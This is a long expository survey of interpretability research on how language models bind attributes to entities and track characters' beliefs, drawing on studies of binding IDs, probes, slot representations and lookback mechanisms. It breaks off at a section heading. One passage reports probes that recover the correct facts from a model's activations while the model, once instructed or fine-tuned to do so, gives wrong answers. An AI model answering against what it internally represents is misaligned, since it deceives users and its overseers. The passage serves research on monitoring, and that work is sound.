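Ordinary text resembles the second condition, since a name like Alice is almost always an entity. Large language models develop binding IDs anyway, presumably because their training data is so varied in other ways. But the networks in this experiment are small and trained on artificial data, so the percentages don't indicate how much variety a large model needs.

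### Does code help?

Code is a plausible source of binding circuits, because a programmer must track which variable holds which value. After the original boxes experiments, Kim and Schuster suspected that code in the training data explained why some models could do the task and others couldn't. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing models with versions of the same models given additional training on code. Its prompts include changes to the boxes' contents, unlike those Prakash and colleagues used.

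Code training clearly helped Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B, but it helped Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B only a little. Model size may matter, and so may the amount of code, since DeepSeek's version was trained on 2 trillion tokens of it and Llama 2's on 500 billion. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether code training builds new circuits or strengthens old ones.

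Additional training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, even for FLoat-7B, one of the two models that arithmetic training had greatly improved in the other study. On boxes whose contents had changed, FLoat-7B scored 5.9% and Llama-7B scored 4.3%, both below a baseline that picks objects at random from those mentioned with the box. On boxes whose contents hadn't changed, FLoat-7B did worse than Llama-7B, scoring 89.3% against 97.9%.

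The two studies word their prompts differently, so neither result refutes the other. Using one wording, Prakash and colleagues found that arithmetic fine-tuning improved one part of entity tracking, and they traced the improvement to better positions and fetchers. But that improvement doesn't seem to help much when the model has to apply changes.

Instruction and chat training, which makes models more useful in conversation, improved the base models, especially the small ones. It had mixed effects on models already trained on code. The best score on changed boxes, 64.9%, came from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama that had received both kinds of training.

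### When fine-tuning changes more

Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three descendants of one model, and they acknowledge that results might differ for other tasks and models. There was also little reason to expect arithmetic training to build a circuit for boxes. Training a model directly on a task it does badly might change it much more.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematics. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B scored 16% to 40% on five kinds of problem, such as adding numbers or continuing a sequence. Fine-tuning all its weights raised the scores to 79% to 100%. The researchers extracted circuits at several points during fine-tuning. Each time, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection and kept the 5% with the strongest effects.

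Most of the components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring, which they contrast with the earlier finding of reuse. The two findings are partly compatible, because counting the heads that two circuits share doesn't show whether those heads still exchange the same information.

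A strict cut-off can exaggerate rewiring, because a connection just above the 5% line may fall below it after a tiny change. But there is some evidence that the changes matter. When the researchers gave more trainable weights to the five layers with the most changed connections, accuracy on one addition and subtraction task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the same number of weights to five random layers.

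Reasoning models go through heavier training than any of these. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared several methods, mostly in small Qwen models. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuits, and most of them stayed until the end of training. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also added many, though about two-thirds of the original heads remained active. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added relatively few heads, and many of those later dropped out. The researchers believe that reinforcement learning mainly improves existing pathways. Whether later training reuses old circuits may therefore depend on the method.

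The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is mixed. Disabling some of them in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of only one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling such heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Park and colleagues found these heads by contrasting the openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from its base model. Some of the new heads may therefore produce the style of a reasoning model and contribute little to solving the problem.

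Both studies of larger changes concern mathematics, not binding. Given their results, we can't safely assume that a base model's circuit works the same way after any amount of further training, and the effect of instruction tuning on the subspaces that separate beliefs from reality should be tested separately. But the studies don't show that later training replaces the binding circuit, and the one direct comparison found that most of the circuit's heads still functioned.

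## How a model keeps several traits attached to several people

Most of the binding tests so far give each entity a single attribute, but stories usually give people several. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, works as a cook and likes cheese. Laura lives in Peru, works as a lawyer and likes tuna, and Kevin lives in Japan, works as a guard and likes honey. The model is then asked what Laura likes to eat.

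If each person has one binding ID, then "Peru", "lawyer" and "tuna" all carry Laura's. The ID narrows nine attributes to three, and the model can pick "tuna" because it is the only food. That wouldn't work if Laura was born in Lima, lives in Paris and dislikes London. All three are cities, so the model also has to track how each one relates to her.

### A cell for each person and relation

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, by the researchers who found ordering IDs, argues that models use two indices for this. The entity index is an ordering ID, and the relation index numbers the relations in the same way. Together they define a cell in a grid, and each cell holds one attribute:

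| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3: James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Gary lives in Berlin, so "Berlin" has entity index 2 and relation index 2.

The researchers generated 1,000 short stories in each of five settings. All the attributes in a setting are of the same kind, such as cities or jobs, so they can't be told apart by the kind of word. The researchers recorded the vectors at the attributes in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the two indices. Two to five directions out of 4,096 were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The vectors formed a rough grid along the top two, with the entities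 spread out in one direction and the relations in the other.

The relation index seems to follow the relation itself rather than the attribute's place in the sentence. Each person's attributes usually come in the same order, so the researchers separated the two by shuffling the order for the second and third entities. The directions learned from ordinary stories still predicted the original indices well (R² of about 0.8). The index also reflects meaning to some extent, since "works as" and "serves as" had similar codes, which differed from those for "hates being" and "dislikes being".

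### Moving the answer to another cell

The researchers tested whether the models use the grid by asking questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the model has to recognise that relation and then find where Jose lives. With a direct question, it could have matched the wording of the story instead.

They then shifted the vectors from one grid index to the next. Changing the relation index at "Perm", or the entity index at "Jose", lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the attribute in the neighbouring cell. Changing either index at the last token did the same. In one example, moving from the first relation to the second changed the answer from "China" to "France". These effects appeared in both models. It is hard to judge how reliable the steering is, because the researchers searched for a suitable strength for each shift and reported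 changes in scores rather than how often the answer changed.

They also moved the vectors of the attributes themselves. An attribute like "Berlin" scored highest when its vector was in its own cell, and its score fell gradually as the vector moved away. Large shifts along the grid's directions made the models much less accurate, but shifts along random directions had little effect.

The grid's location varies between settings. Directions learned from stories about one topic often predicted the indices poorly in stories about another, until the researchers added the average difference between the two sets of vectors. They take this as evidence that the grids share a structure. But they calculated a separate difference for each cell, so choosing which one to add requires already knowing the cell. The added vector alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the unadjusted activations did,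 and the researchers acknowledge that it may contain information about the indices. The evidence for a grid within each setting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grids share a structure.

### Reading statements from the activations

If a model's activations tie Greg to Italy, researchers should be able to read off the statement "Greg lives in Italy" without asking the model anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that do this for Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Their texts give two people a country, a job and a favourite food each. The method works as follows:

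1. Four linear classifiers, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods, examine the vector at every token. Each reports a word of its own kind or nothing.
2. For every country, job and food they find, the method compares its vector with those at the names, using only the binding subspace. It picks the most similar name.
3. The kind of word determines the relation. If "Italy" goes with "Greg", the statement is that Greg lives in Italy.

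The last step avoids the problem that the grid addresses. These probes couldn't distinguish the city Laura lives in from the city she dislikes.

To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues start with a text about two people and erase the binding by moving both labels to their midpoint. The model can then only guess which country goes with which name. Next, they nudge the first name in some direction x and its country in a direction y, and nudge the second pair in the opposite directions. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if x and y restore matching labels. The subspace comes from the matrix of mixed second derivatives:

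H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

The toy model of Alice in France and Bob in Thailand shows why this works. Its third number holds the label, and erasing the labels sets that number to 0 everywhere. If a softmax turns the toy model's scores into probabilities, small nudges give

F ≈ 0.5 + x₃y₃ / 2

Only the third numbers matter, so H has 1/2 in row 3, column 3 and 0 everywhere else. It picks out only the direction that holds the label.

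In Tulu-2-13B, swapping the top 50 of 5,120 directions between two names' vectors was enough to swap their countries, even in texts with three people, although the search had used only texts with two. Distributed alignment search, run on the same two-person texts, found a subspace that worked for swaps between the first two people but not for swaps between the second and third. The binding subspace also handles indirect references. After a text about Greg and Laura, "the former" has much the same binding vector as "Greg".

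### When the answer departs from the record

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. The table compares the probes with direct questioning of the model, giving the share of texts for which each method recovered all six facts and nothing else. Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the recovered list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either.

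| Text | Probes: all correct | Questions: all correct | Probes: overlap | Questions: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer them wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

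The probes recover most of the facts in a story but often get at least one wrong. Some of these errors come from misidentifying an attribute rather than binding it to the wrong person. In Spanish, for example, the food classifier identified the right foods in only 58% of texts.

The last two rows show that a model can have the right pairs in its activations and still give wrong answers. The instruction to answer the opposite is weak evidence of this, because the model has to compute the right answer to give its opposite. Training on wrong Spanish answers is a better test. After that training, most of the pairs were still readable from the activations, though the overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.68.

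A third test concerns gender stereotypes. The texts specify, for example, that the nurse is male and the CEO female. According to estimates from the study's charts, Tulu-2-13B answered correctly in all cases that fit the stereotype but in only about 56% of those that went against it. The probes scored about 93% and 83% on these cases, respectively. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds gender to people and how it answers questions about them.

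The later work on cells gives some reason to doubt the first half of that conclusion. In the same model, predicting the entity index from the word "male" or "female" was 95% accurate for stereotypical texts and 94% for the others, so the correct binding was apparently present almost every time. But the researchers had fitted their method to texts with the same template, so it may work less well on unfamiliar sentences.

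The propositional probes also work less well with more people. With three, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping their binding information worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions may be unrelated to binding and add noise.

### Two people on one token

Both methods look for an attribute at the word that names it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a token can also carry information about a character described earlier. Their texts describe eight characters, with four sentences for each that imply a trait such as calm or brave. They took the vector from a middle layer of Qwen3-32B at the end of every sentence and tried to predict from it the traits of the current character and all previous ones.

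An ordinary probe looks for "calm" in the same direction everywhere. Their probe has several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns which to use for each character at each point in the text. With four slots, it computes

prediction = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

where h is the vector at the full stop, each W is a classifier for the 15 traits, and the weights α sum to one. A single slot gave an accuracy of 29.7%, two gave 47.0% and four gave 56.3%, against about 7% for guessing. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed a similar jump from one slot to two.

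One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot, specialised in the character being described. Another, the prior-entity slot, specialised in the character just before. The two slots are nearly orthogonal, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their classifiers' weights, so reading one picks up little of the other. The traits also have different patterns of similarity in the two slots, so the prior-entity slot isn't a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. The probe recovered the traits of characters before these two much less well, except for the first character in the list.

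The model uses the prior-entity slot for questions about how neighbours relate. In a list where Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, the person who came after Alice is Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice, and copied the vectors at Bob's and David's sentences into the original. Those sentences have the same wording in both lists and differ only in what precedes them, but the patch still moved the answer from Bob towards David. Patching the keys worked better than patching the values, as we would expect if attention heads search for a token where the previous person is Alice.

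The researchers also asked the model whether any neighbours have opposite traits. Adding "the previous person is uncool" to the vector at Bob's "cool" made "yes" more likely, and the opposite change made it less likely. This happened only when they changed the input to the MLPs, so the model seems to combine the two slots there.

But the model doesn't use the prior-entity slot to look up facts about one person. When the question was whether anyone is tall, changing the vectors in Alice's sentence changed the answer, while changing those in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The same happened when the model was asked to name the tall character. A probe can read Alice's height from Bob's tokens even though the model doesn't use it there. Belinkov described this problem with probing evidence.

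### One object, two owners

This limit matters when a sentence gives two people different relations to one word. The test uses statements like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to complete a sentence about what Bob prepares. In the grid, "food" would have to be in two cells at once, one for what Alice prepares and one for what Bob consumes.

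Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected by chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also often made mistakes. Even a score of 75% wouldn't count as success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two bindings on each object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each fact at a different name. The difficulty therefore seems to come from putting two bindings on one token.

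Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. They had to answer immediately, so they couldn't rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones first. So a language model can get past the limit without written reasoning, and Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways it might do this. It could compress "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" into one vector each and add both to "food". It could keep each person and verb together in a separate slot. Or it could store one fact on "food" and the other on the full stop, so that no token holds two bindings. Nobody has looked inside these models to see which they do, so their success isn't evidence that they use the prior-entity slot more freely.

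### People and products

None of these studies directly compares people with inanimate entities. The studies of slots and propositional probes used texts about people. The grid study comes closest, because one of its five settings is about products, such as a boot that one country manufactures and another bans. In both models, the products formed the same kind of grid as the people, and steering worked for them too.

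That suggests a model doesn't need a special format to give a person several attributes. But the settings also differ in their relations and attributes, so small differences between people and products would be hard to detect. A proper comparison would change only the entity, as in "Sean was sent to Mexico" and "The boot was sent to Mexico."

### Who said what

In a conversation, the speakers are entities too, and a model has to track which of them said what. Bogdan and Lindsey repeated their experiment with a user and an assistant taking turns to describe characters. They again found current-entity and prior-entity slots, but no fixed slot for the user or the assistant. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier. The results were not clearly different when the user and the assistant each described themselves instead of a third person. These self-descriptions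 came from the same pool of invented character sketches, so the result shows only that the model does not treat first-person statements differently.

Emotions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. A summary of the work, *anthropic emotions 2026*, describes the two as nearly orthogonal. It adds that the emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't persistently track a character's emotional state. The vectors may therefore work more like the current-entity and prior-entity slots than like a lasting record of how each person feels.

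In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) tested how well a model attaches facts to speakers over a longer history. Their SpeakerBind benchmark interleaves separate conversations between several users and one assistant. The users discuss the same topics but report different facts, so answering a question like "What hobbies did I practice?" requires identifying who is asking and who said what. With its weights unchanged, Qwen3.5-9B answered 71.9% of the questions correctly with written speaker labels and 24.2% without any.

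Xu and colleagues also replaced the labels with vectors computed from recordings of the speakers' voices by a small network trained for this purpose. The model scored 70.4%, almost as high as with the labels, so it can attach facts to an entity without a name. When they assigned the relevant statements to the wrong speakers, accuracy fell to 3.0%. These results don't show which binding mechanism the model uses, because they measured only its answers.

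Even with correct labels, the model listed all of a user's facts on a topic only 56.9% of the time, compared with about 80% on questions about how a user's situation had changed. As with the boxes, a model may link each fact to the right user and still fail to list them all.

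## How a model tracks what two characters believe

The answer to a question about someone's home or job depends only on what the text states about that person, but the answer to a question about their beliefs also depends on what they have seen. BigToM, a set of test stories from 2023, isolates this difference. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and doesn't in another. The test question is what she believes is in the pitcher.

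### Probing for beliefs

The first studies looked only for the answer in the activations, not for how the model computes it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a BigToM story followed by a statement about the pitcher. For each attention head, they trained two linear probes on the activations at the last token, one to predict whether the statement is true and the other to predict whether Noor believes it.

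| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains… | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

The truth of the statement depends only on which milk it names. Whether Noor believes it depends on both the milk named and what she saw, and knowing only one of these gives a 50% chance of guessing her belief correctly. A linear probe should therefore predict her belief poorly unless the model has already combined the two.

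Many attention heads carried enough information to judge whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, most heads were no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the most informative heads in the direction that stands for "Noor believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push mostly made the model favour the false-belief answer, whether or not the character had seen the change. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38.

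Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to twelve Pythia and Llama 2 models. The truth of the statement was readable from the first layers on, and the character's belief only from the intermediate layers. Larger models and fine-tuned models did better. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the successful probes weren't just memorising noise. But changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter could lower the accuracy for characters' beliefs. (The changes they tried included adding ten random tokens to the statement, and adding a second statement from an unrelated story.)

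Zhu and colleagues also describe the truth probe as reading the model's own belief. That is a further claim, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions a representation must meet to count as belief-like. A more important limitation for studying how models track characters is that a probe can find Noor's belief at the end of the story without showing how the model worked it out.

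### Stories built for patching

Prakash and colleagues set out to trace that process in their study of Bob and Carla. BigToM was a poor fit because patching requires pairs of stories that differ in one detail, and BigToM's stories often stop making sense when a detail changes. In one, someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the story is edited so that the gate stays closed, the rest of it still describes the flood.

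They therefore wrote the restaurant stories, a dataset called CausalToM. The stories draw on lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and the researchers can change each item separately. Every question has the form "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", with either character and either container. In the version without visibility, the story doesn't mention who can see whom, and the right answer about the other character's container is "unknown". The version with visibility adds two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions."

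Of the fifteen models they tested, only the first three in this table got more than 80% right in both versions. The other rows show some of the remaining twelve.

| Model | Without visibility | With visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction tuning | 0.87 | 0.43 |
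| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Having to account for who saw what made the task harder for every model except the largest. Qwen2.5-14B could already distinguish Bob's and Carla's drinks before instruction tuning, but it mostly failed when visibility mattered. Using visibility seems to require an ability beyond binding, although accuracy alone can't show whether that ability needs a separate mechanism.

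The researchers studied the three best models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment uses 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answers correctly. The results therefore describe how the model gets these questions right and don't explain its mistakes.

### Pointers and addresses

The central finding is a pattern that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information and leaves them at different tokens, so that a later token can find an earlier one by matching the copies. A lookback has four parts:

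- The **source reference** is the original piece of information, such as the ordering ID at Carla's name.
- The **address** is a copy of it at an earlier token that holds something the model may need.
- The **pointer** is another copy, at a later token where the model needs that thing.
- The **payload** is what the model fetches. It sits beside the address, in the same vector.

In an attention head, the pointer supplies the query, the address supplies the key, and the value contains the payload. The pointer and address needn't be identical, as long as the query and key computed from them have a high dot product.

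The induction head, a well-known kind of attention head, also looks back. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. That wouldn't be enough here, because the word after "Carla" in the story is "grabs". In a lookback, the model has already placed Carla's ordering ID at the word "coffee", where it can find the ID when asked about her.

### One question, step by step

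Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gets to "coffee" in five steps:

1. It assigns ordering IDs. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second of their kind.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and the object to the drink. The vector at "coffee" now has the address (second character, second object), and beside it the payload "second drink". The vector at "beer" has (first character, first object) and "first drink".
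3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up their IDs from the story and pass them to the last token. Together they form the pointer (second character, second object).
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches "second drink". This is the binding lookback. The last token now holds the place of the right drink but not the drink itself.
5. "Second drink" becomes a pointer in its turn. It matches the ID at "coffee", and this time the model fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

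By patching one layer at a time, the researchers located each stage in Llama-3-70B:

| Tokens | What the patch moves | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks in the story | The address, and the drink's own ordering ID | 33–38 |
| Last token | The pointer to the right drink | 34–52 |
| Last token | The drink, as the model fetches it | 52–56 |

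The steps go to the same token twice, first for a number and then for a word. This seems a roundabout way to find "coffee", so we need evidence that the model does it.

### A patch that produces a third answer

The best evidence comes from a patch at the last token. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the right answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, but the right answer is "tea".

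The researchers save the vector at the last token of the second run and copy it into the original run. There are three possible outcomes:

| What the vector holds at that layer | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet that identifies the drink by its place | coffee |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer |
| The drink itself | tea |

When patched between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answers "beer", which is wrong in both runs. "Beer" doesn't occur in the second story, so the patch can't have carried the word across. It carried "first drink", which the remaining layers applied to the original story, where the first drink is beer. When patched after layer 56, the model answers "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then it has retrieved the word.

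This patch is also evidence against the idea that the last token holds only Carla's identity. A lexical signal of the kind that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found would lead the model back to Carla's own drink, coffee. Order clearly outweighs the lexical signal here, though the lexical signal would probably matter much more in a story with twenty characters.

Patching only a subspace of the vector gave the same pattern as patching all of it. The researchers also compared the subspace with the weights of the attention heads, and found that the queries of heads in the later layers read from it most strongly. This comparison is weaker evidence than patching because it doesn't change anything in the model.

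### Back to the names

For the earlier stages, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the same words but the two sentences in the opposite order. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original run with those from the second story, where "beer" comes second and "coffee" comes first. The words stay the same, and only their places in the order change. When the vectors are replaced in layers 33 to 38, the answer about Carla's cup changes from "coffee" to "beer", which is the expected result if the pointer (second character, second object) now matches the vector at "beer".

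The next experiment tests whether the address and the pointer really are two copies of one source. The researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and the objects with ones from a story in the opposite order, which makes Carla and her cup first. The effect depends on whether the vectors at the drinks stay frozen:

| | Pointer for Carla's cup | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Predicted answer |
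|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | second, second | first, first | second, second | coffee |
| Patch, drinks frozen | first, first | first, first | second, second | beer |
| Patch, drinks recomputed | first, first | second, second | first, first | coffee |

The model behaved as predicted. When the drinks were frozen, patching layers 20 to 34 changed the answer to "beer". When the model could recompute the drinks, the patch had little effect, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. If the model had used the ordering IDs for only the pointer or only the address, freezing the drinks wouldn't have made this difference.

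The researchers also changed the character's ID without changing the object's, using questions whose answer is "unknown", such as what Bob believes about the cup. The pointer for that question is (first character, second object), which matches neither drink. When they changed the character part to "second", the pointer matched and the model named a drink. The model therefore needs both parts to match. Llama-3-70B can apparently bind three terms that all vary, which Feng and Steinhardt's tests left open. It uses two IDs in one address instead of a single label for the whole group.

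It remains unclear what the numbers count. Each sentence of a CausalToM story introduces one character's action, one object and one drink, so "second character" and "second object" could both mean "second event", as Zhou's work on the order of facts would suggest.

It is also unclear how the model arrives at "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for their hypothesis returns a drink when the pointer matches one of the two addresses, but has no line for the case where neither matches. An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the head still retrieves something when the match fails, and some component has to detect the failure. This matters for the question of mindreading because, in the stories without visibility, "unknown" is the only answer that differs from what is actually in the container.

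### When Bob can see Carla

When Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what he believes is in the cup becomes "coffee". But the sentence about visibility comes after the drinks, so the model can't add Bob to the address at "coffee". It has to link Bob to "coffee" at a later token.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for cases where one character can see another. The model creates what they call a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the question receives a payload that lets the model include Carla's action in what Bob knows.

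To test this, they took vectors from a story where the character can see the other one and patched them into a story where he can't. Then they looked for the layers at which "unknown" changed to the right drink:

| Patched tokens | Layers where the answer changes |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Up to layer 23, the information is still at the visibility sentence, and after layer 31 it has reached the question. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works alone. The researchers think the lookback takes place in these layers, and that each patch fails because it replaces only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match.

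This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than for the other two lookbacks. Several heads could produce the same pattern without matching IDs, by simply carrying the information forward over these eight layers. A patch at one end would then move only part of the information, and a patch at both ends would move all of it. The patch at the last token ruled out such alternatives because it produced an answer, "beer", that only a pointer could explain. The visibility experiment produced no comparable answer.

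Prakash and colleagues conjecture that the payload contains the ordering ID of the observed character. This would fit with the binding lookback, which starts a few layers later. A question about Bob and the cup gives the pointer (first character, second object), and nothing matches it. If the payload adds Carla's ID, the model can also search for (second character, second object), which leads to "coffee".

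Their evidence comes from blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to the first, to the part of the story about the observed character, or to both. Each block made the patch less effective. Some of this effect is expected up to about layer 15, because the second sentence still has to retrieve the characters' ordering IDs in those layers. But the effect continued in later layers, which suggests that the sentence also collects other information about the observed character, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

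A much simpler payload would also work. With two characters, seeing the other one means seeing everything, so the payload could be a flag that makes the model ignore who filled the container. The model would then treat Bob as knowing whatever is in the cup, without linking him to Carla. A story with a third character, whom Bob can't see, would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers tried stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models succeeded when the stories left out who could see whom, but none could answer reliably when the stories included it. We would expect this if the models used something as crude as a flag, though they may have failed on the longer stories for other reasons.

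### Other models and other stories

The main experiments gave the same results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, although the researchers patched only whole vectors there and didn't search for subspaces. In Qwen2.5-14B, the binding and answer lookbacks also appeared in stories with three characters and no visibility. So the mechanism isn't limited to one model or to stories with two pairs.

BigToM is a harder test, because its stories are more varied and include real false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues could run only some of their experiments on it, in Llama-3-70B, and they call the results preliminary. One experiment repeats the patch that gave the surprising answer, copying the vector at the last token from an unrelated story into Noor's. In this version of Noor's story, the right answer is "almond milk", the second of the two states mentioned. The unrelated story's right answer is "thrilling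 plot", the first of its two states. Copying the vector in layers 33 to 51 changes the model's answer to "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. Copying it from layer 59 on changes the answer to "thrilling plot".

So for a while the model represents the answer only as "the first one", in a form that works for both a plot and a pitcher of milk. The visibility experiments showed a similar pattern. Patching the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26.

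The BigToM stories, however, allow a shortcut. They describe the character's initial belief before the change, so a model could learn to answer with the first state if the character missed the change and with the second otherwise. The model would need to track what the character saw, but it wouldn't need to bind a belief to that character. CausalToM is better in this respect because the question can be about either character.

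In both sets of stories, the pointer at the last token encodes the place of the right answer, but the subspaces that hold it differ significantly. Prakash and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The cell-based grids also varied in location from one topic to another, so this may be a general feature of binding. This difference means that a subspace found in one set of belief stories isn't where the model keeps beliefs in general.

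### Machines in place of Bob and Carla

The algorithm for stories without visibility gives a number to each of the two characters, two objects and two states, then finds the state whose address matches the question. None of these steps refers to a mind, so the algorithm would work just as well if the "characters" were machines.

Prakash and colleagues report no version of this kind, but one is easy to design. Machine A fills a bottle with beer, and Machine B fills a cup with coffee. Each machine keeps a log of only its own actions. When asked what Machine A's log lists for the cup, the model should answer "unknown", for the same formal reason as in Bob's case. Stating in the story that Machine A's log also receives Machine B's entries would add the equivalent of visibility.

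The binding and answer lookbacks would probably work the same way in both versions, since the experiments with shapes, boxes and products all showed much the same binding for things as for people.

The visibility lookback is harder to predict. It lets a model apply facts about one character to another, and tracking a log that copies another log requires the same operation. But training texts often describe people seeing each other and rarely describe linked logs, so a model might have learned a way to handle "can observe" that doesn't extend to machines.

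A better test than comparing accuracies would be to save the vector at the last token of the machine story, at about layer 40, and patch it into the story of Bob and Carla. If the answer changed to the drink in the corresponding place, the two stories would share a pointer that the same later layers can use. The visibility sentence would need a separate patch, from the sentence about the linked logs to the one about Bob. A failure wouldn't show that the model treats people specially, because two sets of belief stories already keep their pointers in different subspaces.

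Even if every patch worked, the result would cover only part of what mindreading requires. No character in CausalToM ever believes anything false, although Prakash and colleagues describe their account as covering both partial knowledge and false beliefs. Each character fills one container, nobody changes the contents afterwards, and the right answer is always either what is really there or "unknown". *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) takes up the harder case, where the text describes a container that holds one thing while Carla believes it holds another, and the model has to keep track of both.

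## How a model separates a belief from reality

A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The correct answer is "blue" if the question is what Anna thinks and "red" if it is what colour the cup really is, so the model needs both colours and has to keep them apart. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a preprint from July 2026, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han looked for where the model does this.

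The researchers argue that the model stores both the believed colour and the real one in the same kind of value slot, a subspace that holds an attributed value such as a colour. They argue that only the router, a subspace at the question, separates belief from reality. The router selects the frame, which is the perspective a value is read under, here Anna's belief or reality.

Most of their interventions use base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They also tested some instruction-tuned versions.

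### Ruling out recency and copying

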